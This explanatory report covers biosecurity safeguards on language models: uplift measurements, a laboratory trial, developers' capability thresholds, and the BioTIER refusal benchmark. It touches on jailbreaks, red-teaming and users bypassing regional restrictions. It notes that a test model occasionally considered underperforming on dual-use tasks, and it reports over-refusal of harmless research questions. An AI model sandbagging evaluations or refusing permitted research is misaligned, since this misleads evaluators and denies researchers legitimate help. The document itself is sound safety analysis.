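# Safeguards against biological misuse of language models, and how well they hold up under adversarial testing

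## Who might misuse a model for biology, and which safeguards exist

Biologists use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise scientific literature, help plan experiments and suggest why an experiment failed. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon could use them in the same way. The underlying knowledge is called dual use because it can serve both legitimate research and harm. Developers therefore add safeguards to their models. A safeguard should limit uplift, which is how much more a would-be attacker can achieve with the model than with other sources such as web search, while keeping the model available to researchers.

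These safeguards target deliberate misuse. Laboratory accidents are a separate problem, and GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that they deserve more attention, as do "gray zone" actors such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, whose intentions are benign or ambiguous.

### Novices, groups and states

Successful biological attacks are very rare, and a shortage of biologists cannot fully explain why. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Yet the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people. Few people want to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely also have deep biological training and resources. The worry is that language models could supply some of the missing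 training.

How much difference a model makes depends on the attacker. A lone novice lacks nearly all the necessary knowledge, practical skill and equipment. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, designed its 2025 safeguards mainly against people closer to the novice end of the range. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, for example an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

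A funded group can buy equipment and recruit people with some training, but may still fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people when it attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the group had not worked out where and how to release what it had made. Researchers at the think tank CNAS (2024) describe the record of terrorists, apocalyptic groups and lone individuals attempting biological attacks as "unnerving".

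A state programme already has experts, laboratories and materials, so a model probably saves it time more than it gives it new capabilities. The Soviet Union ran a very large programme, and the US State Department has voiced concern about the possible capabilities of four countries today. CNAS still judges large-scale attacks by states unlikely in the near term, because biological weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state mostly has to be deterred, according to a policy analysis covered in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026).

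Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists bypassed the company's regional restrictions and used Claude for dual-use biology, several of them on state-supported research. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. It also notes that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, since a capable actor can make each request look like ordinary science. A safeguard that looks for stated bad intent will therefore tend to catch the people least able to carry out an attack.

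Another way to rank actors is by what they know before they use a chatbot. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) separates explicit knowledge, which a textbook can contain, from tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice. Following the sociologist Harry Collins, it divides tacit knowledge into a weak form (things people could write down but usually don't), a somatic form (skill in the hands and senses) and a communal form (what a working team or profession knows together). The paper draws on earlier research on weapons programmes, which found that tacit knowledge was a binding constraint.

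A model trained on text could plausibly recover much of the weak form of tacit knowledge, but it is harder to see how it would convey the rest. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) nevertheless argues that models may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge, though its participants worked only on computer-based tasks and did no laboratory work.

### From intent to attack

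Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, divides the route to a deliberate attack into two phases. In planning and design, an actor forms the idea, gathers information and writes a plan. In physical execution, the actor obtains materials, produces the agent and releases it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides the route more finely into ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification, and says language models could provide some help at every stage. Both divisions simplify the process. As Batalis notes, real projects backtrack and repeat steps because experiments fail.

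Written advice matters most in the planning phase, though people disagree about how much it matters even there. Batalis points out that much of what a chatbot offers is already widely available in papers, laboratory guides and online videos, and that scientific papers are detailed because other scientists must be able to repeat the work. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risk, responded to this line of argument in Transformer that asking one question and getting the pieces put together is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. The two claims are compatible, because a public fact can still be out of reach for someone who does not know that it matters, and a model that answers follow-up questions can help with that problem.

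After consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic concluded that a model would contribute to biological weapons mainly by helping repeatedly over a long period, because making them takes knowledge and skill, often fails and usually involves bottlenecks. Anthropic therefore did not design its 2025 protections to stop people from obtaining single, commonly available facts. By this reasoning, a safeguard can let an occasional answer through and still work if it reliably interrupts a long project. A safeguard that blocks nine questions in ten may be of little use if an attacker can rephrase the blocked questions until they pass.

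An attacker who gets help from a model still needs materials and hands-on skill. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information out of a model is "one small step" on a long pathway. The attacker must still obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a bioengineering researcher thinks AI tools already let moderately skilled people do design work that once needed experts, but agrees that nobody can manufacture a virus without access to the biological supply chain.

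Guerra's team has proposed four lines of defence: managing access to information, keeping materials from attackers (for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA), detecting misuse early, and responding to attacks and tracing them to their source. Safeguards on language models belong mostly to the first line, though some monitoring belongs to the third. Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that capabilities are advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

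### Where a developer can place a safeguard

To build a language model, a developer first trains a large network on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of numbers (the model's parameters, or weights) until the network predicts the next piece of text well. The network picks up biology from this text. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and rewards the answers that human or automated raters prefer, which turns the text predictor into an assistant and can also teach it to decline requests. The developer can then publish the weights, producing an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. Or it can keep the weights and run the model on its own servers, where every prompt comes from a user's account and every answer passes through the developer's software. The developer of a hosted model can therefore apply safeguards to the training text,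 the later training, the prompts and answers, and the user accounts. A developer that publishes the weights loses control of the prompts, answers and accounts.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, published its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* in July 2025. The taxonomy sorts the available protections by function and lists which techniques the Forum's members had written into their own safety frameworks by then.

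| Safeguard layer | What the developer does | Standing in members' frameworks, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting capability | Keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by filtering the training text, or tries to remove it later | Some members list data filtering |
| Shaping behaviour | Trains the model itself to decline harmful requests (refusal training) | All members list it |
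| Detecting and blocking | Runs separate automated systems, such as classifiers, that judge prompts and answers and can block them | All members list automated monitoring; some list specially trained classifiers |
| Controlling access | Decides who may use the model and which abilities they get | Some members list staged release; identity checks count as experimental |

In the taxonomy's fifth category, developers help others defend themselves, for example by sharing information about threats with companies that make synthetic DNA. The Forum wants such outside measures because models get cheaper to train, and once another developer offers the same ability without protections, the careful developer's safeguards may no longer matter much.

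The taxonomy lists known weaknesses for every technique, and the Frontier Model Forum's answer is to use several layers whose failures are unrelated. Suppose two layers each miss one harmful request in ten. If they fail independently, about one request in a hundred gets past both, but if the same trick defeats both, the figure stays at one in ten. The Forum made no claim about which combination works best because researchers were still learning how to measure resistance to new attacks.

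### Attacks, tests and errors

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Most jailbreaks work on some questions and fail on others. A universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful questions in a domain. Developers worry about these more, because an attacker who needs weeks of help can't practically invent a new jailbreak for every question, so Anthropic's 2025 protections concentrate on them. Some universal jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, and Anthropic considers those unlikely to help an attacker. A count of successful jailbreaks is therefore of little use unless the tester also checks the quality of the answers.

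Red-teaming means testing safeguards by having people or programs try to defeat them. It can reveal weaknesses but can't show that none remain, and the results depend on who was trying and for how long.

Safeguards also block some harmless requests, such as a vaccine researcher's routine question about a virus. These errors are called false positives. A developer can nearly always block more attacks by accepting more false positives, so a blocking rate is hard to interpret without the matching false-positive rate. Residual risk is the risk that remains with all safeguards in place. It depends on how often the safeguards fail, how many people would attempt an attack, and how much a model would help them.

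### From early tests to reliance on safeguards

Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, had been testing models with their developers since February 2023, according to *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023), which the firm's executive chair gave to a US Senate forum. In July, Anthropic described its own tests in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Over six months, it had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who questioned its model through a private interface without the monitoring used on the public product. The model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, rarely in most areas studied but more often in others, and larger models did better. Anthropic judged that models would probably give an attacker little help at that time but that this help was growing, and thought the risk could become real within two to three years.

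In the same project, simple changes in training made the model better at distinguishing harmful from harmless uses of biology and "meaningfully" reduced harmful outputs. Classifier-based filters made it harder to collect the many connected pieces of expert information an attacker would need. Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive and gave no figures for either effect, so the post is better evidence that developers had found workable methods than that those methods were strong.

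The 2025 AI Lab Watch blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes two ways to argue that a model is safe. A developer can show that the model lacks dangerous abilities, or that it is safe despite having them. Until the spring of 2025, the leading companies relied on the first argument. They then began to say that their strongest models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. Anthropic said this about Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI about ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI about Grok 4 in August.

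Anthropic switched on the stronger protections for Opus 4 as a precaution while its tests continued. It had not determined that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out. This still shifted the burden of proof. A developer that cannot show its model lacks the dangerous ability has to base its case for release on the safeguards around the hosted model and on the security that prevents theft of the weights, because thieves could remove the safeguards.

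The blog post found the published evidence for this uneven. It said Anthropic and OpenAI had decent evidence that their protections were fairly robust, but not a full safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. It said Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, and it called xAI's claims dubious. It also described the danger as models helping extremists, not states. A commenter objected that OpenAI had earlier reported that one of its research tools could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat.

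That objection has become stronger since then. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models were well below the point of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could not give the same assurance for its current models. It has released its recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, with restrictions on a much wider range of dual-use biology.

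## Measuring how much an unprotected model helps

A safeguard can only withhold help that the model would otherwise give. If a chatbot helps an attacker no more than a search engine does, blocking its biology answers inconveniences researchers without protecting anyone. If it helps much more, a safeguard that fails even occasionally may leave too much risk. Developers therefore try to measure this added help, called uplift, before they decide how strong the protections should be and how many false positives they will accept.

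Testers need a model without safeguards, because refusals would hide what it can do. In 2026, Anthropic ran many of its biological tests of Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, on an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards against harmful answers. Even that version occasionally considered refusing or underperforming on dual-use tasks, though Anthropic thinks this had little effect on its conclusions.

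In the cheapest tests, the model answers exam questions. In others, the model alone or a person using it writes a laboratory plan. In the most expensive tests, people work in a laboratory, some with a model and some without, and researchers compare what they achieve.

### Exam questions

The Virology Capabilities Test is probably the benchmark that developers of biological safeguards watch most closely. SecureBio wrote this fixed set of 322 questions with known answers to measure whether a model can troubleshoot virology experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models score between 55% and 61% without human help, matching teams of top virologists.

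Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written soon after the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, rates this test well above two other common ones because it targets practical know-how that people rarely write down. LAB-Bench, one of the other two, covers general biology research. Part of it asks the model to find errors inserted into published laboratory instructions, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. The biology questions in the other, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, resemble a science quiz, perhaps because its designers wanted a tool for research on making models forget hazardous knowledge.

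Governments have built private tests too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions on which people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. Models first passed that score in early 2024 and have since exceeded it by up to 60% in relative terms, which puts the best score at about 61%. On the questions about troubleshooting experiments, the most advanced systems score almost 90% higher than experts, also in relative terms.

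As Epoch AI argues, a model that does badly on such questions probably adds little risk, but a model that does well may or may not help a real attacker. Exam questions are already well posed and each tests a single answer, whereas someone attempting a long project has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the work.

### Plans written with a model's help

The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a dual-use virology procedure, some with frontier models and some with the internet alone. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute scores AI-generated protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. It has tested selected protocols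 in a laboratory to check that the scale is valid.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If one person in ten had succeeded with the internet alone, about one in three would have succeeded with a model, and if half had succeeded without a model, about four in five would have succeeded with one. The institute's report gives the ratio but not the two success rates, which would be more useful to a safeguard designer.

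*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, covers a broader range of computer-based work. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without models over two months. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each worked either with models or without them, usually on a single long task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Those working with models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

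Access to models raised adjusted accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's main result, 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, although the abstract presents it as a multiple of accuracy. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without them. Experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no model, scored 22%. Novices with models outscored the experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison.

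Models working alone often did better still. On LAB-Bench the best unaided model scored about 61%, while novices with models scored 42%, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could have given. On one long virology task, access to a model made no clear difference (53% with it, 58% without). The researchers had given every participant the key published paper for that task, and they suspect that this removed the part of the work where a model helps most, which is finding the right literature. That explanation fits the earlier argument that someone may not find a public fact if they don't know to look for it. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

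The study's most quoted result, as stated in the abstract, is that 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite safeguards. The body of the paper is more cautious, stating that these participants gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards". Automated annotators produced the figure from mostly free-text responses, so it would include participants who never mentioned safeguards. Developers may also have wanted their models to answer some of the questions. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, the first model to which Anthropic applied its stronger protections. The result suggests that the ordinary safeguards of mid-2025 rarely hindered novices, but it doesn't measure how well a classifier holds up against an attacker.

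### A laboratory trial

The best evidence on physical lab work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial ran at the non-profit Active Site between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and gave all of them four hours of training in using chatbots. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

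Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a non-pathogenic virus as the end product. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and participants had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff graded the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

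Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so Hong and colleagues found no sign that models helped novices finish the sequence. They had planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and a separate panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with a large hindrance or a substantial benefit.

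The intermediate results suggest a modest benefit. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split four of the tasks into smaller steps and tracked 22 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group had completed each step in all but one case.

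After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pools the evidence from all five tasks and allows for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that access to a chatbot multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value, given the model's assumptions) of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. Because they chose this analysis after the fact, it deserves less weight than a planned one. The upper limit is the most useful result, because an average effect much above two and a half times looks unlikely for these novices, tasks and models.

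That limit does not directly apply to a real attack. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they also worked only four hours a day, could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks, restrictions that a determined attacker would not face.

### Why written tests and laboratory work disagree

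Part of the explanation is that text teaches physical skills poorly. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work conveys sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than a written answer.

Novices also struggle to use a model well. In most biology benchmarks, specialists write the questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may fail to spot a bad answer. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". These errors hurt most in the DNA assembly task, where models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. The model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones at about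 the same rate.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND reanalysis of the participants' transcripts, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) find that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and conclude that missing tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This matters for safeguards because better models would change little if poor manual skill had caused most of the failures, but if bad advice caused many of them, the same novices could do better with the next generation of models. As an example, Rodriguez and colleagues describe a mid-2025 model that picks the wrong materials and method where a 2026 model picks the right ones, though they compare only the advice, which nobody had to carry out.

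Researchers also disagree about how much protection the remaining physical difficulty offers. Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. The trial partly supports this view, because more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells with no teacher or chatbot. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence, so learning one basic skill was not enough for most novices to complete a longer series of tasks.

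The UK AI Security Institute reports a more worrying result from its internal studies. Novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. In the Active Site trial, by contrast, heavier use did not predict success in growing cells. The institute published no numbers for its studies, and the link between use and success could exist even if the model didn't help, because persistent people may both ask more questions and finish more experiments.

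No published laboratory trial has yet compared novices with and without a 2026 model. The Scale AI study also used models from 2025. There is good evidence that models have improved at answering biological questions, some evidence that their practical advice has improved, and no direct evidence on whether a novice with a current model finishes more laboratory work than one without. The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab could run such a trial. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that one of its two aims is to make sure AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

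### Turning results into decisions

A developer can't run an eight-week laboratory trial before every release. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, after newer models had appeared. Companies instead define capability thresholds in advance and use faster tests to judge whether a new model may have reached one.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody adds protections. OpenAI requires biological safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High level of its *Preparedness Framework*. It first applied this level in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer.

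Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, known weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team working on novel weapons could use it in place of a world-leading specialist they would otherwise have to recruit.

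In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether the model passes CB-1, and treats it as if it does. Mythos 5 scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks that developers use to test end-to-end planning, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. The lower score was slightly worse than an earlier model's, but Anthropic does not interpret this as a loss of ability. Mythos 5 apparently lost points because it wrote shorter answers that skipped small steps included in the scoring guide. The style of an answer can therefore change a score enough to matter near a threshold.

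Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Its strongest evidence that the model might meet the threshold came from a defensive exercise. Six teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that such work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI tools.

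If general biologists with a model can match specialists, the model may be replacing scarce expertise, which is what CB-2 describes. But six teams is a very small sample, and all of them had the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate rather than a measured difference from unaided teams. Designing a defence for crops may also be easier or harder for a model than the work an attacker would need.

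Other tests gave mixed results. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with 57 people at the leading edge of the field on an RNA sequence design task, and the model roughly matched the top human performers. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios. The non-expert teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one.

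Anthropic judged that two weaknesses kept the model below the threshold. It recombined published ideas well but seldom produced new ones, and its strategic judgement was poor. For example, it continued with plans after detecting flaws in them, and it proposed optimistic designs that reviewers made it revise. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before launch, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. Anthropic still expected Mythos 5 to speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially raise their chances of success, so it restricted frontier biology research in Fable 5 despite judging the model to be below the threshold.

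Anthropic has kept the same classification for later releases. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model gives limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons. In July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, again "with some uncertainty" about CB-2.

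### The case against the tests

Sceptics have good reasons to distrust restrictions based on test scores. When Epoch AI reviewed eight developers in 2025, simple question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already reached or neared the maximum score on most public benchmarks. Once every strong model passes a test, it can no longer distinguish a slightly useful model from a dangerous one. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a preprint on the gap between what the evaluations measure and an estimate of actual risk.

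Outsiders often can't interpret the less standardised tests. For one trial of Opus 4, Anthropic set its threshold for serious concern at five times the performance of people using the internet alone. Epoch AI pointed out that those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and the system card did not explain how the scale worked. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a dangerous task could help an attacker, but this hardly justifies withholding the range of a scoring scale or the methods testers used to get the best performance out of a model. Developers also have a commercial reason to find less risk than there is. As far as Epoch knew, four of the eight companies had published nothing on whether they had tested for biological risk.

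The sceptics' more basic objection is that nearly all these tests leave out practical laboratory skill and the expensive infrastructure that virologists say is hard to assemble without attracting notice. Epoch AI accepts both points but thinks they can be overstated, since many people already have access to laboratories and experts do not treat hands-on skill as uniquely important.

It nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its protections. The existing tests did not show that a model could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, but they made it plausible enough that nobody could rule it out. Developers make essentially the same argument. They say that a company that waits for proof of serious uplift may get it only after releasing the model, whereas it can relax unnecessary safeguards later. The laboratory trial has not overturned that reasoning,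 because its results are consistent with a benefit of up to about two and a half times per task, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

Precaution is a better argument for having safeguards than for making them any particular strength. A developer that cannot distinguish a small uplift from a large one also cannot tell whether a restriction on legitimate research is justified. The quality of the CB-2 evidence therefore matters even when everyone agrees on the verdict. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that the decision relies heavily on subjective judgements from possibly fewer than ten experts. The reviewers also suspect that the RNA design test understated the model's ability, because they estimate that the human participants had two to ten times more resources.

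The reviewers' main complaint is that there was no independent check. Anthropic let outside organisations examine a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for other risks, such as its ability to act autonomously, but disclosed no comparable assessment for chemical and biological risk. The reviewers propose that a third party should at least see all the unpublished data behind the decision and be able to ask follow-up questions, as SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's recent risk reports.

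## Deciding which biology questions to refuse

A developer has to write down which biology questions its model should decline, even if measurements of uplift are uncertain. Refusal training, classifiers and access programmes all enforce those rules. If the rules are wrong, a more accurate classifier will only block the wrong requests more consistently.

The subject of a question is a poor guide to its danger. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. The stated purpose of a request may not show whether it is dangerous either. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη και βιολογικά όπλα* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant proposal on how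 a virus spreads and escapes immunity. Such work can lead to vaccines, but this project was to take place at a military research institute, and Anthropic could not work out what it was ultimately for.

### Sorting biology into tiers

SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, has published a detailed proposal for which biology questions models should refuse. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides biological knowledge into three sets. The first, Catastrophe Avoidance, is a very narrow group of the most dangerous topics, such as ways around the screening of DNA orders. The paper recommends that developers keep this material out of training data and that models refuse to discuss it with anyone except specially vetted testers. The second set covers dual-use research methods with notable potential for misuse, which the paper says models should discuss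 with verified scientists but not with the general public. The third set, Related Biology, should be open to everyone. It includes harmless questions about alarming subjects, because a mention of biological weapons is not enough reason to refuse a question.

Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote 542 test questions by hand (249, 149 and 144 for the three sets). A question entered the benchmark only if reviewers agreed on it after three rounds. The writers varied the questions' tone, length and directness so that a model could not score well by reacting to particular words.

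Marshall and colleagues asked each of 52 models from ten developers every question ten times. If the developer's filter blocked the request, they counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller language models read the reply and voted on whether it contained the information the user had asked for. Vague or generic replies counted as refusals, but answers with warnings did not. The three graders agreed in about 96% of cases.

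The benchmark measures the share of the 398 questions in the first two sets that a model refuses and the share of the 144 harmless questions that it answers. The refusal rate varied greatly between models, and for some it changed within weeks.

| Model | Refused, first run | Refused, 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (highest) | 96.4% | not re-run |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
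| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-oss 120B (highest open-weight model) | 47.1% | not re-run |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (lowest, open-weight) | 5.6% | not re-run |

The re-run models had kept the same names, so the developers had presumably changed the safeguards around them. The change is visible in Gemini's refusals, none of which came from a separate filter in the first run and nearly all of which did in July.

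Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's most heavily protected models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 76.3% and Opus 4.7 at 78.7%. Their mistaken refusals clustered in the themes closest to those a model should refuse. The strictest models therefore show some trade-off between refusing harmful questions and answering harmless ones. But Gemini's July score rose by 28 percentage points with almost no loss of harmless answers, so a developer starting from a low refusal rate can apparently improve a lot before its model refuses many more harmless questions.

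The refusal score is hard to interpret because it combines two sets of questions that SecureBio wants developers to treat differently. A model that refused every question in the most dangerous set and answered every question in the middle one would score about 63%. GPT-5.5's first result, 67%, could therefore mean that OpenAI enforces a narrow refusal policy well or a broad one badly. A high score can also hide poor results on particular themes. Most of the 52 models answered every question in one of the most dangerous themes, which SecureBio does not identify publicly, and the four best-scoring Claude models also did poorly on it.

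Marshall and colleagues asked single questions without follow-ups, translations or jailbreaks, and they did not check whether the answers were correct. Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving funded the work, and several AI companies offset some of the development costs. The researchers state that no funder had a role in the questions, the analysis or the paper.

### A narrow line or a broad one

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes some developers as refusing many biology questions and others as refusing very few. SecureBio wants developers to refuse only a narrow range of questions, but to enforce that limit strictly. Only a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of biomedical research articles bear on catastrophic misuse.

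The number of innocent users strengthens this case. Suppose that one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous. A rule that also blocks a tenth of the harmless requests will stop about a thousand of them for every dangerous one, even if it catches every dangerous one. Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to have their models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers depend on them.

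BioTIER also supports the Frontier Model Forum's worry about developers who add no protections. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 questions that BioTIER's writers thought a model should refuse to answer for the public, and only ten were reliably refused by all 52 models. Anyone Claude refuses can try another model, though a weaker one may get the details wrong. A strict safeguard on the strongest model can still withhold the extra ability that only that model has.

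The argument for refusing a broad range of biology questions starts from Anthropic's belief that Fable 5 could give malicious users, including state weapons programmes as well as individuals, capabilities they could not find anywhere else. Capable actors can disguise their requests as those of ordinary scientists, so a short list of forbidden topics would miss some of these requests. A rule that covers whole fields would catch more of them, but only by also blocking real scientists.

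The disagreement therefore depends partly on which attacker a developer is worried about. A novice trying to make a known weapon (the concern behind CB-1) needs answers to a fairly small set of dangerous questions. For the well-resourced teams behind CB-2, competent help with ordinary virology might itself provide uplift, and no narrow list of refused questions would cover that help. The case for a broad line is only as strong as the evidence that a model is near CB-2, and whether Anthropic's current models are near it remains a matter of judgement.

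Classifiers make mistakes near any boundary, so a broad line can also serve as a margin for error. This is a reason to accept false positives close to the line, but a weaker reason to refuse general explanations, which BioTIER suggests Anthropic's models also do. Marshall and colleagues found that the Claude models refused conceptual questions more often than other developers' models, whose refusals were more concentrated on practical questions.

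### Refusing more and refusing the right things

A model that refuses many requests may be catching dangerous ones, or it may be refusing biology requests in general. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart with agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps, such as opening files and running software.

Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks and 46 red-team tasks. The routine tasks come from published research and often contain alarming vocabulary. In one, the agent designs small proteins that bind to a toxin, as researchers do when they develop antivenom. The red-team tasks are fictional and sound innocent. In one, a user asks for help producing a protein whose sequence is in an attached file, and the agent has to analyse the file to discover that the protein is toxic.

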